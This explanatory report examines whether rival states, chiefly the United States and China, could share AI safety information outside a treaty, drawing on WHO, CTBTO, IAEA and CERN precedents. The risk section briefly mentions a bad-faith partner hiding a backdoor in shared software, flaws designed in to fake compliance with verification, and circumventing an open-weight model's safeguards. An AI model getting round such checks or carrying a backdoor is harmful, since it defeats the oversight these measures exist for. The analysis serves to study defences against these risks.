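# Technical cooperation on AI safety with states outside a treaty: scope and limits

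## What is technical cooperation with a state outside a treaty?

In late February 2026, a month after the United States left the World Health Organization (WHO), American government scientists took part remotely in the WHO meeting that chooses the strains for the next influenza vaccine. According to Michigan Public's *Despite U.S. pull out from WHO, reps were (virtually) at the table* (2026), the US health department said that the scientists would contribute expertise and surveillance data and that the decision to leave still stood.

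Technical cooperation with a state outside a treaty means that the treaty's members exchange data, methods or test results with that state without giving it a vote or asking it for a political commitment. A *state outside*, or non-party, is a country that has not joined the relevant treaty, organisation or network. The exchange can continue even while the non-party objects to the agreement and the members regret its absence. Whether this could work for information about AI safety is an open question. It matters most for the United States and China, which build the most capable AI systems and have very little political agreement about them.

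### Party, signatory, member, observer

A *party* to a treaty has accepted its obligations, usually by ratifying it, which means completing whatever approval the state's own law requires and then depositing a formal document. A *signatory* has only signed. Signing expresses support for the treaty's aims, and Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The full obligations apply only after ratification, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains. A *member* belongs to an organisation, votes in it and normally pays contributions. An *observer* can attend meetings but cannot vote.

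One country can hold several of these positions at once. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. According to the Council of Europe, the United States is an observer at the organisation, helped draft the convention and has signed it. It has not ratified the convention, so it is not a party. France is a member of the organisation but has not signed in its own name. The Council of Europe does not list China in any of these roles.

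A *technical body* is an international organisation or network whose main work is measurement, research, standards or monitoring. It usually rests on a political agreement that settles who votes, who pays and what the members owe one another. The United Nations separates the technical and political functions in its own AI work. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives governments a common body of evidence. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026), gives them a place to debate what to do. Technical-only cooperation is possible because a government can find an organisation's politics intolerable and still find its measurements useful. The separation is never complete, though, because the members fund the measurements.

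### How an outsider takes part

Observer status is the most formal route to cooperation. Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Holy See and the United States have it at the Council of Europe, and all five took part when the members drafted the AI convention. Six countries that the organisation lists only as non-member states, including Australia and Argentina, also took part, which suggests that being invited matters more than having observer status.

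A state outside the treaty can use the treaty body's data without having a seat on the body. It usually shares its own data too, as American laboratories now do with the flu network. This works only while each side has something the other wants.

In a joint experiment, the two sides measure the same thing together. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union ran the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each country's scientists measured the force of a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, credit the experiment with helping to advance arms control agreements. Both countries had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited such tests, but neither had ratified it when the experiment took place, so neither was a party to it.

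Two governments can also cooperate directly instead of going through the international body, and the help can go only one way. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, the devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. The United States benefited from Soviet weapons being harder to fire by accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

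Finally, an expert can attend in a personal capacity and speak for no government. This form carries the least risk for the home government, which can disown whatever the expert says, but it is also the weakest because nobody has promised to supply anything. Much contact already happens this way. American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the Americans' most frequent foreign partner, though most AI safety papers by American researchers still have no foreign co-author. The American and Chinese governments have cooperated far less on AI.

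These forms differ in how much contact they require. Bucknall and colleagues use *cooperation* to cover both *coordination*, in which several parties acknowledge shared views or agree to pursue common goals independently and in parallel, and *collaboration*, in which they pursue a shared goal jointly. Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 nations and the EU affirmed common intentions for AI but undertook no joint work. Their example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. They concede that scholars have not settled on how to use these terms. The distinction is still useful because collaboration usually requires giving another government access to something sensitive, while governments can coordinate without sharing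 their models, code or staff.

In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was an important agreement about AI between rivals, but by these definitions it was coordination, because each side looks after its own command system and neither gets to see the other's.

### Why AI is a harder case

AI is *dual-use*, meaning it has both civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026 that the line between the two is blurring, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. Dual use alone does not set AI apart, because enriched uranium also goes into both power stations and bombs, and governments have cooperated on nuclear safety for decades.

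Safety knowledge is easier to separate from dangerous knowledge in some fields than in others. It was easy to separate with the early permissive action links, and it is with earthquake monitoring, which detects underground nuclear tests without teaching anyone to build a warhead. With AI, the two often come together. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it to make models safer, but it also makes them perform better, so a government that shares an advance in it may be strengthening its rival's product. Tests raise a related problem. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the testers must know what useful help would look like, and that knowledge is itself sensitive.

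AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who owns it. Governments own nuclear weapons and can choose to share information about them, but companies own the most capable AI models, and much of what is known about the safety of those models comes from training them, testing them and observing their failures. Some of this knowledge is public. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all report testing for some dangerous capabilities. It also describes testing as an immature science, in which rewording a question can change a model's score significantly. A score alone is therefore of limited use to a foreign institute, which has little means of checking it without running the model. Open-weight models are an exception, because their developers have published the trained parameters and anyone with the hardware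 can repeat the test.

A company's willingness to share is not enough either, because the company answers to its home government. In June 2026 Washington cut off all foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models for two weeks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026). An exchange with a foreign state can therefore need consent from both the owner and the government, whereas a seismic station needs only one consent. Guterres has a broader worry, that power is passing from states to "a small number of companies and persons". He added that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon sits in two countries and a few companies, dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports. If he is right, the few states with the most to share also have the most reason to hold back.

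### Who is inside what in late 2026

No treaty governs the safety of advanced AI in general. According to Scholefield and colleagues, existing initiatives rest largely on voluntary commitments or broad principles. There are many proposals for a treaty, and they differ widely. Among those Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, some would regulate models trained with at least 10²¹ operations, while others would start at 10²⁵, which is 10,000 times higher. Scholefield and colleagues propose that a network of AI safety institutes audit the largest models, with authority to pause development.

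The nearest thing to such a treaty is the Council of Europe convention, the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and covers the most capable models only where they affect those. It is not in force. In October 2026 it had 21 signatories and one ratification, deposited by the EU on 15 May, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, in the Dutch government's treaty database. Article 30 requires five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states (Council of Europe, 2024). The EU is not a member state, so all three of those are still missing. After the fifth qualifying ratification, three months must pass, and the convention takes effect on the first day of the following month. If four more signatories, three of them member states,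 had ratified in the first week of December 2026, it would have taken effect on 1 April 2027.

Even in force, the convention would leave out most of what rivals worry about. It excludes national defence altogether and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could itself interfere with rights. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions, including those for most private-sector activity, to limit the convention's effect. "Exemption" overstates the gap for companies, because each party must still address the risks they create, though it may choose how. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to private actors, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has opted for "other appropriate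 measures".

Article 25(2) of the treaty commits the parties to exchange information about AI's significant effects on rights and democracy, including risks found in research or in the private sector, and encourages them to involve non-parties. The treaty's exemption for research and development expressly excludes this paragraph, so the exchange can cover models that are still in the laboratory. The exemption for defence has no such exception. The wording on non-parties is weak ("encouraged", "as appropriate") and does not oblige anyone to share information with them. Even so, China could take part in this exchange more easily than it could join the treaty. Only Council of Europe members, the EU and the non-members that helped with the drafting may sign. China did not help, so it could join only after the convention enters into force, by invitation and with the unanimous consent of the parties.

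A broader effort began on 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety that the UN and the government of Barbados held in Bridgetown. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres called on governments to develop such a framework within a year, with independent and credible oversight. dpa-AFX quotes a weaker request, to "begin discussions". According to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, the organisers wanted common principles and methods that each state could adapt to its own system. The summit was not meant to produce a treaty or binding rules. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so most of the year will fall under his successor.

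Much of what Guterres asked for is nevertheless technical. Governments could exchange independent methods for evaluating powerful systems, and information about serious incidents and near misses, with a state that had signed nothing. Of his requests, oversight is the one that needs a political agreement. French President Emmanuel Macron pressed the opposite approach in a video message to the same summit, dpa-AFX reports. He argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI security that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. This would require a political commitment, which technical-only cooperation does not.

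One argument is that the lack of a treaty matters little at this stage. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that states almost never begin with a comprehensive regime for a new technology. They begin with narrow, practical measures against particular risks, as the piece says happened in civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance. This seems right as a description of how governments start. It is less convincing as a reason to do without treaties, because the international rules for investigating aviation accidents rest on the Chicago Convention of 1944, which is a treaty.

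Whether a state is "outside" depends on the agreement. The United States, unlike China, was a founding member of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government AI safety institutes. But the United States is outside the WHO and has not ratified the Council of Europe convention. If American officials write rules for dealing with outsiders, presumably with China in mind, other governments could apply the same rules to the United States.

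## How do existing technical bodies work with states that have not joined?

The United States is now outside the WHO, but its scientists still help choose the flu vaccine. Three other bodies have worked with outside states for decades: the International Atomic Energy Agency, the organisation that monitors the world for nuclear tests, and CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. All four have been through political crises. Some of the exchanges survived and others ended, and the reasons help show how far states could use a similar arrangement to share information about AI safety.

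### The WHO influenza network

Influenza viruses change all the time, so manufacturers have to update the vaccine regularly. The process starts when a National Influenza Centre, usually a public laboratory, tests swabs from people who are ill. It sends a selection of the viruses it finds to one of seven larger laboratories, the WHO collaborating centres. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs one of the seven. The national centres run 6.7 million tests a year and send around 20,000 samples on, according to *The Fate of Flu* (Whiteman, 2025), a report for the American consumer group Public Citizen. Scientists at the collaborating centres sequence the viruses and test them in ferrets.

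Twice a year the WHO brings experts together to compare the results and recommend strains for the next vaccine. National regulators and manufacturers handle the steps that follow. Manufacturers need at least six months to produce the doses, according to *WHO updates all 3 viral strains*, a report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre. The February meeting therefore has a hard deadline, because a late decision would delay the autumn vaccines.

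Americans could still attend these meetings after their government had left WHO, partly because invitations go to laboratories and individual experts, not to governments. For the September 2026 meeting, WHO (2026) invited representatives of the collaborating centres, the regulatory laboratories, the national influenza centres and a network of animal flu experts. The CDC's laboratory was as useful to the network in February 2026, after the withdrawal, as it had been in December.

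The WHO publishes the recommendation, so a country outside the organization can read it for free. The more valuable benefits are the viruses, which arrive from all over the world, and the "candidate vaccine viruses", the starting material for mass production in eggs. To get these, a country needs a laboratory in the network. A laboratory that serves as a National Influenza Centre accepts terms of reference that commit it to sharing flu data and samples. The CDC also contributes to the network by making the chemical reagents that other laboratories use to identify viruses. Whiteman reports that by 2017, 83% of the network's laboratories abroad had registered with the American warehouse that supplies the reagents.

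Long before the American withdrawal, the network had a serious dispute with a WHO member. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus, objecting that foreign companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesia could not afford. Its complaint was about getting too little in return for its samples, not about membership. Four years later the WHO's members agreed on a framework under which manufacturers that use the network contribute money and promise some of their products.

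On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the WHO. CIDRAP (2025) reported in February that the WHO had heard nothing from the CDC since 24 January, and that the CDC had stopped reporting to FluNet, the network's database of test results. The United States still reported human infections with new types of flu, as the International Health Regulations require, and the US Department of Agriculture still publicly posted its findings about H5N1 in animals, where the WHO could read them. The CDC and the American drug regulator joined the strain selection meeting in February, but the CDC confirmed this only on the first day.

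Membership is evidently a poor guide to whether a country will share data. Withdrawal from the WHO takes a year, so the United States was still a member when it held back flu data. Its withdrawal became final on 22 January 2026, and a month later it contributed data to the strain selection.

The exchange did suffer in between. In NPR's *Why next year's flu shot might not be as good* (2025), Demetre Daskalakis, who led the CDC's work on respiratory diseases until August 2025, said that the agency received 427 samples between February and July of that year, 60% fewer than in the same months of 2024. Only 12 countries had sent any, and by the end of August the CDC had received two candidate vaccine viruses instead of the usual dozen or so. The drop was partly due to money, because the WHO pays to ship many of the samples and had just lost its largest funder. Daskalakis also worried that other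 countries had become wary of sharing with the United States.

By February 2026, a WHO official was saying that shipments had dropped in 2025 because of the funding gap, but that the laboratories' efforts had then raised the number of viruses shared. Michigan Public reports that many rich countries had started paying their own postage, which left the WHO's money for poorer ones. Both accounts can be true, since Daskalakis was counting what reached one laboratory in six months, while the WHO was describing the whole network over a longer period. The WHO did not say whether the CDC's own share had recovered.

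Two of the strains that the WHO recommended in February 2026 came from American samples, one from Missouri and one from Pennsylvania. In September the experts chose the same strains again for the southern hemisphere, according to CIDRAP's *WHO selects viruses for 2027 southern hemisphere flu shots*. This counts against what Daniel Jernigan, another former CDC official, feared would happen if the Americans took part only by video, which was that scientists from other countries would have less reason to pick viruses circulating in the United States. But it is early to be confident, because this kind of influence would fade over years, and Jernigan did not think the recovery in samples meant things were back to normal.

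### The nuclear test ban organisation

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force, because nine of the 44 named states that must ratify it have not done so. The United States and China are among the nine, although both have signed. Until the treaty takes effect, a Preparatory Commission, usually called the CTBTO, does the work of the future organisation. All 187 signatories are members of the Commission (CTBTO, 2025), and its tasks include running the monitoring system provisionally.

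Access to data therefore depends on whether a state has signed the treaty, not on ratification. The United States and China both belong to the verification system of a treaty that neither has ratified. This is an odd position, and perhaps a more promising one for AI than any open to a state that has not signed.

The system consists of 337 facilities in 89 countries. Different stations detect tremors in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles. Scientists had worked out much of this design before diplomats agreed the treaty. Host countries' stations send their measurements to a data centre in Vienna, where analysts combine them into lists of events with times and places. The centre passes the raw data and the lists to the signatories, but leaves each government to decide whether an event was a nuclear test. A state can therefore accept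 the measurements without accepting someone else's accusation.

A formal right of access is of little use to a government without seismologists. In its annual report for 2025, CTBTO (2026) describes a programme to give every signatory the capacity to fetch and analyse the data.

India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. They get much less data than signatories do, and how much depends on who requests it. According to a CTBTO fact sheet (2026), national tsunami warning centres "in States Signatories" can receive data in near-real time. By that wording, India's centre does not qualify, even though it issues tsunami warnings for countries around the Indian Ocean. The fact sheet sets no such condition for scientists, who can use selected data to study whales, climate change or the timing of the monsoon. An Indian seismologist may therefore be able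 to work on recordings that the Indian government cannot receive live.

Governments outside the treaty can also become observers, as Pakistan has. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group in Washington, Pakistan also expressed support for the treaty in 2018, when CTBTO officials held their first meeting in the country. The following year the CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, offered India observer status and access to the monitoring data. The Weekend Leader's *Nuclear test ban body offers India 'observer' status* (2019) reports that Zerbo said ratification was not possible for now and that India was not being asked for it. The offer listed the data separately from observer status, which suggests that observers do not automatically get access to the data.

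Zerbo's offer came close to technical-only cooperation as the previous section defined it, but it was also a way to recruit India. NDTV describes its purpose as helping India make an informed decision on the treaty. The CTBTO has a reason to share data widely, since more users mean more support for the system, but also a reason to withhold some, since a state that already gets everything has less reason to sign. It is hard to see why else it would restrict live tsunami data to signatories, when one more feed must cost little to send and the people it might save have no say in whether their government signs.

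Observers do not have to give the organisation station data, and India and Pakistan supply none. Pakistan had not signed an agreement to build and certify a station on its territory, according to South Asian Voices, and India objected to having its stations on the treaty's list at all. This leaves gaps in the network, but it can still detect an explosion in either country because the ground shakes far beyond the border and stations elsewhere record it. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, although North Korea has never signed the treaty or supplied any data.

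The monitoring arrangement under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty may have lasted mainly because a government that withdraws its cooperation hides very little and makes the measurements slightly worse for everyone, including itself. When Russia revoked its ratification of the treaty in November 2023, it remained a signatory and said that its stations would keep sending data.

### The International Atomic Energy Agency

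The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), by contrast, admits states that have not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency dates from 1957, thirteen years before the treaty took effect, and joining one has never required joining the other. India, Pakistan and Israel belong to the agency but have stayed out of the treaty, the political bargain in which most countries promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. All three pay dues and vote at the agency's annual conference, and India usually sits on its governing board.

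Countries that make this promise let the agency inspect all their nuclear material. In the three outsiders, the agency inspects only the facilities and materials named in an agreement. They often signed these agreements because a foreign supplier would not sell them a reactor without one. Israel's agreement covers a small research reactor at Soreq that the United States provided, but not the reactor at Dimona, which most experts connect with Israel's weapons. Pakistan accepts inspectors at the power stations it bought from China, but not at the reactors where it makes plutonium.

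At a named facility, the operator gives the agency its accounts of nuclear material. Inspectors check these against their own measurements and use cameras and seals to cover the time between visits. The agency analyzes the results itself, keeps the details of each plant confidential, and publishes only general conclusions. For these three countries, it concludes only that the items under inspection stayed in peaceful use. It cannot draw conclusions about the rest of the country. In return, the state gets the technical help and safety advice available to all members, and it can buy equipment that suppliers would otherwise refuse to sell.

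Among states outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, India has gained the most from technical cooperation. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it from the rule against selling nuclear technology to states without full inspections. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection by 2014 and chose which eight to leave out. Supporters of the deal argued that inspecting 14 reactors was better than inspecting the handful covered before. Critics replied that it rewarded India for staying outside the treaty, and that imported fuel for the civilian reactors would free India's own uranium for bombs. Both sides seem right, and the argument about fuel applies to any dual-use technology, because help with a civilian programme also helps the military one.

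The worst rupture came after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in June 1981. The reactor was under the agency's inspection, and the annual conference responded by suspending technical assistance to Israel. A year later the conference rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials. In response, the United States, the agency's biggest contributor, walked out and stayed away for several months. Israel kept its membership.

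### CERN, Russia and the Dubna institute

CERN's member states run the Large Hadron Collider, the world's most powerful particle accelerator. Russia never became a member. As an observer, it paid nothing into the general budget but took part in the experiments with its own money and equipment (T-invariant, *Window to the West*, 2024). About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN before 2022. They brought hardware that included detector parts made from more than a million brass shell casings, left over from the Soviet navy's wartime stock.

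At CERN, each experiment pools its data, and physicists from all the participating institutes analyse it together. An institute from a non-member state gets time at the machine, a share in the data, its name on the papers and training for its students. In return, it must provide the work and equipment it promised. CERN's founding convention bars the laboratory from any involvement in military work.

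Two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, CERN's governing Council suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations. Later in March it backed a halt to all exchanges of money, materials and staff with Russia and Belarus, and stopped admitting new people from their institutes. Scientists already at CERN could carry on. CERN's formal agreements with the two countries ran for five years and renewed automatically unless one side gave six months' notice. In December 2023 the Council decided to let them lapse, and CERN set the end dates at 27 June 2024 for Belarus and 30 November 2024 for Russia.

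Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) describes the effects of ending CERN's cooperation with Russia. CERN and its partners had to find 2.3 million Swiss francs a year to run the experiments, and another 50 million for upgrades that Russia had promised to supply in kind. Around 90 scientists found posts in Europe or the United States and could stay. About 100 doctoral students had to leave, but kept access to their data for a year to finish their theses. CERN had more than two years to prepare, and used the time to move tasks and know-how to other institutes. Its director for research thought this had worked in most cases.

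The Council made an exception for one institute in Russia, the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, north of Moscow. JINR is formally an international organisation with its own member states, and it had its own agreement with CERN. A CERN spokesperson gave JINR's international character as the reason for the exception, according to Swissinfo. Ukraine's delegate to the Council answered that Russia dominates the institute. The delegate is right about budget and staffing, since Russia pays over 80% of JINR's budget and more than nine in ten of its staff are Russian.

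T-invariant reports that a proposal to end CERN's agreement with JINR fell short of two-thirds of the votes in March 2024 because Germany abstained. The CERN Council's *Two-Hundred-and-Seventeenth Session of the Council* (2024) records that the Council decided in June not to terminate the agreement. It then renewed automatically until January 2030. Gianotti, CERN's director-general at the time, told staff in *News from the June 2024 CERN Council Session* (2024) that the restrictions of March 2022 remained in place. JINR has no observer seat, and the two sides start no new projects. Physicists told The Insider (2024) anonymously that from December 2024 CERN would accept only JINR scientists who had worked there before, which excludes new students.

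CERN's link with JINR has continued through two more years of war. Hryn'ova (2026), in *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe*, found that 244 people from JINR, including family members, had access to CERN's site in November 2025, and that 80 more researchers had access to its computers. In *La recherche scientifique comme arme dans la guerre hybride*, the same physicist, publishing as Berger-Hryn'ova (2026), counted 320 JINR scientists at CERN in May 2026. Ukraine imposed sanctions on JINR in August 2025. The CERN Council's *Two Hundred and Twenty-Eighth Session of the Council* (2026), which lists the decisions of June 2026, does not mention JINR.

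Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian who works on one of CERN's experiments, thinks other countries should impose sanctions too. Her argument is mostly about people and skills. The Raduga design bureau, whose cruise missiles have struck Ukrainian cities, is also in Dubna. JINR staff teach at the local university, where since 2023 they have trained 30 engineers a year for a drone factory. JINR's computing centre runs on software and expertise from CERN, and Raduga and its factory used to be official participants in the project.

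This is a serious case, though it does not trace anything from CERN to a particular missile. Much of it rests on JINR's own lists of partners, which Hryn'ova herself points out are padded with foreign institutes that do not know they are listed. The ties to local industry may be exaggerated too. The evidence about training is harder to dismiss, because a physicist who learned to manage enormous computing systems at CERN takes that knowledge home whatever the convention says about military work. Physics World asked JINR about the claims for *Joint Institute for Nuclear Research 'deeply embedded' in Russia's military efforts*, and a spokesperson said that nobody from its administration could comment.

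### What made exchange last, and what AI shares with it

| Body | Useful at once to both sides? | Reveals military capability? | Does the outsider contribute? | Who owns what they share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO influenza network | Yes, every season | Hardly at all | Yes: viruses, tests, reagents | Mostly public laboratories |
| CTBTO | Yes, for those who get the live data | Yes, but stations abroad can record it anyway | India and Pakistan send no station data | Governments |
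| IAEA | Yes: trade in return for assurance | Only at facilities the state has agreed to open | Yes: dues, records, access | Governments, or operators under their control |
| CERN | Slowly, over years | Not directly, but skills carry over | Yes: staff, equipment, money | Public research institutes, jointly |

In these cases, exchange stopped or nearly stopped because of a war, an air raid or a president's order, not because a state was outside the treaty. Two of the governments concerned were members of the body at the time. Political events elsewhere can disrupt a technical arrangement, even one kept free of politics.

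How soon a break would do harm seems to matter more. Without the flu network, the American government would have had to choose a vaccine within weeks on much thinner evidence. CERN could do without Russia's institutes after two years of preparation and some tens of millions of francs, and few people outside physics noticed. But a partner does not have to be irreplaceable for exchange to last. The flu network deliberately keeps spare capacity, with several laboratories doing the same work, which made it less vulnerable to American pressure. The United States came back because it needed the network at least as much as the network needed it.

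Procedure also mattered, at least in Dubna's case. JINR's agreement survived because it renewed automatically unless enough members voted to end it, and in March 2024 not enough did. If renewal had required a two-thirds majority, the same vote could have ended the link. The rule did not save Russia's own agreement, so such a default can keep an exchange going when members are unsure about it, but not when they firmly oppose it. It would still be easy to include in an agreement about AI.

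AI safety information only partly has the first feature in the table. If someone finds a way around the safeguards of a Chinese open-weight model, American officials can use that information immediately because Americans are running the same model. Information about a weakness found in many companies' models is useful in the same way. A score alone for a closed model is much less useful. AI also has no equivalent of the February meeting, a date by which both sides must have pooled what they know or go without.

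On military capability, AI resembles the nuclear cases far more than influenza. Testing how well a model can break into computer networks measures a safety risk, but a rival could also use the results to judge how good a weapon the model would make. The CTBTO can work with equally sensitive information because stations in other countries can detect an explosion, whereas training an AI model produces no tremor for them to record. Satellites can see a large data centre and perhaps estimate its power supply, but they cannot show what a model there can do. Foreign testers therefore need access, which whoever grants it can withdraw. Open-weight models are again the exception, because anyone can download and test them.

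The outlook for contributions is better. The United States and China both have advanced models, people who can test them and a growing number of failures to report, so each could provide something the other lacks, as the CDC does in the flu network. Most other countries would be closer to the position India would have been in had it accepted Zerbo's offer. They would receive the data but have little leverage if it stopped coming.

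All four precedents fit AI worst on ownership. Companies take part in the flu network mainly at the end, when they turn a public recommendation into a product, whereas AI companies would be involved from the start because they own the models. The IAEA comes closest. Its inspectors enter commercial plants and keep trade secrets, and its practice of inspecting only named facilities would suit a government that was willing to open its companies' civilian models but not its military ones. But plant operators must admit the inspectors because their government has signed a binding agreement, and technical-only cooperation on AI would have to start without one.

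## Which AI safety information can be shared with a rival state?

A government could give a rival its written procedures for reporting AI accidents without much worry, but sharing techniques for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities might be reckless. Most of the AI safety work that two rivals would want to exchange falls between these extremes, and Bucknall and colleagues have tried to sort it by risk.

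### Four risks and four areas of work

Working with a rival on AI safety carries at least four risks. First, the work could make AI more capable everywhere, which is a problem for a government that wants those gains for itself or thinks them dangerous in anyone's hands. Second, it could help the rival in particular, which matters most to whichever country is ahead. Third, it could expose secrets about things other than AI. For example, researchers need detailed knowledge of a country's networks to estimate what an AI-assisted cyberattack could do to them. Fourth, a partner acting in bad faith could use the work to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides will use.

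Bucknall and colleagues then grade four areas of work against each risk.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Advances the rival's AI | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
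| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

*Verification* means checking a claim about an AI system. If a company says that it trained a model on a certain dataset, a verification method can confirm or refute the claim without the more intrusive step of asking what else the company knows. Similarly, a method of proving how much computing power a training run used does nothing to improve the model. Bucknall and colleagues compare verification with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries fly over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, so that each side knows in advance how much the other will see.

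Such checks still carry some risk. Building them into chips may require detailed knowledge of a rival's hardware, and an inspector who counts the chips in a data centre will also see its security measures. A partner could also design in a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

*Protocols* are written procedures and standards, such as a shared definition of an AI incident or an agreed way of protecting a model's parameters from theft. They rank lowest on every risk because they mostly record what both sides already know. Their problem is political, because governments and companies have used international standards to favour their own products. Bucknall and colleagues cite Chinese actors imposing telecommunications standards on foreign companies in China, but call this kind of misuse the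 exception.

*Infrastructure* means the shared computers and software used for safety research. If two countries built a computing cluster for safety experiments, either could also use it to train a harmful model, though sharing the cluster would give each a better chance of noticing what the other does with it. Testing software is less of a concern, and the Network has already used British and Singaporean platforms in a pilot joint test.

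*Evaluations* are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Sharing them can indirectly help a rival improve its models, because developers can use the tests to measure progress and can use testers' techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. Tests of whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks also draw on secret expertise, while tests for false or biased content avoid most of these problems.

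Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on the other two areas, though they do not advise against trying those. These grades are the judgement of 22 experts, who reasoned from examples and precedents and did not measure how much any country had gained or lost from an exchange. They also left out the benefits of cooperation, which is a serious gap, since protocols are safe to share largely because they contain little that is new. The categories are also broad. Tests for political bias and tests for bioweapons expertise are in the same row of the table, although a government would treat them very differently.

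### How safety work becomes dual-use

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, gives three examples of how safety work can serve other purposes.

Training from human feedback works regardless of what the people rating the answers prefer. Developers can use it to make a model respect freedom and equality or follow Chinese Communist Party ideology. An improved version of the technique would make a Chinese model more obedient to whoever trains it, which an American might see as improving safety or as strengthening censorship.

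A test of hacking ability is dual-use in another way. Such a test gives the model a series of tasks and scores its success, so that its developer knows how dangerous it is. But a developer can also use the same tasks to train the model to hack, by rewarding it when it succeeds.

RAND's third example is research into what goes on inside a model. Researchers do this mainly to find evidence that a system is safe, but a few of their discoveries have inspired more efficient designs. Those designs are no safer than the old ones, and they especially help developers who are short of computing power, such as Chinese companies under American export controls.

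A safety measure with no other use can still increase the danger if it leads people to take more risks, just as a driver with seatbelts and good brakes may go faster. RAND worries that China would put a model that was somewhat more reliable, but still not reliable enough, into military systems where a failure could start a crisis.

Some technical work has fewer of these side effects. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for subjects that American and Chinese experts could safely discuss in unofficial ("track II") talks. They suggested methods for detecting when a model is behaving abnormally, methods for discouraging models from acquiring power, and research on keeping AI systems safe when they interact with one another. The last seems particularly suited to rivals. Trading algorithms that reacted to one another contributed to the 2010 "flash crash" in financial markets,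 and if American and Chinese systems start to interact on a large scale, neither country will be able to make those interactions safe alone. But Guest and Williams warn that a detailed account of such methods could reveal how the systems behind them work.

RAND proposes that the United States and China talk mainly about non-technical matters, such as risk management, red lines that no model should cross, and how to run an AI safety institute. The United States might learn more than it gave away. When RAND published its commentary, all three of China's regulations on AI systems already required some form of incident reporting, so Chinese officials had practical experience that Americans lacked.

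### Chinese authors and later revisions

Bucknall and colleagues all worked at institutions in Europe or North America. A framework for cooperation between rivals is of little use if only one side accepts it, so Chinese researchers' views matter.

Researchers from Tsinghua University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing, helped write *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), which approaches the question through economics. A public good is something that nobody can be kept from using and that does not run out when others use it, like a stable climate. Knowledge about AI safety is often like this, but governments have a reason to keep some safety techniques to themselves because the techniques also make AI more powerful, a problem that Blomquist and colleagues call "safety-capability entanglement".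 Practices for governing AI and responding to incidents have much less of this problem, since any country can adapt them without making them less useful to the others.

This is consistent with the low grades for protocols. Blomquist and colleagues add that the experts and institutions needed to apply a shared practice are scarce, so a country that receives the document may be unable to act on it. This shortage is a problem for most of the world but hardly for China.

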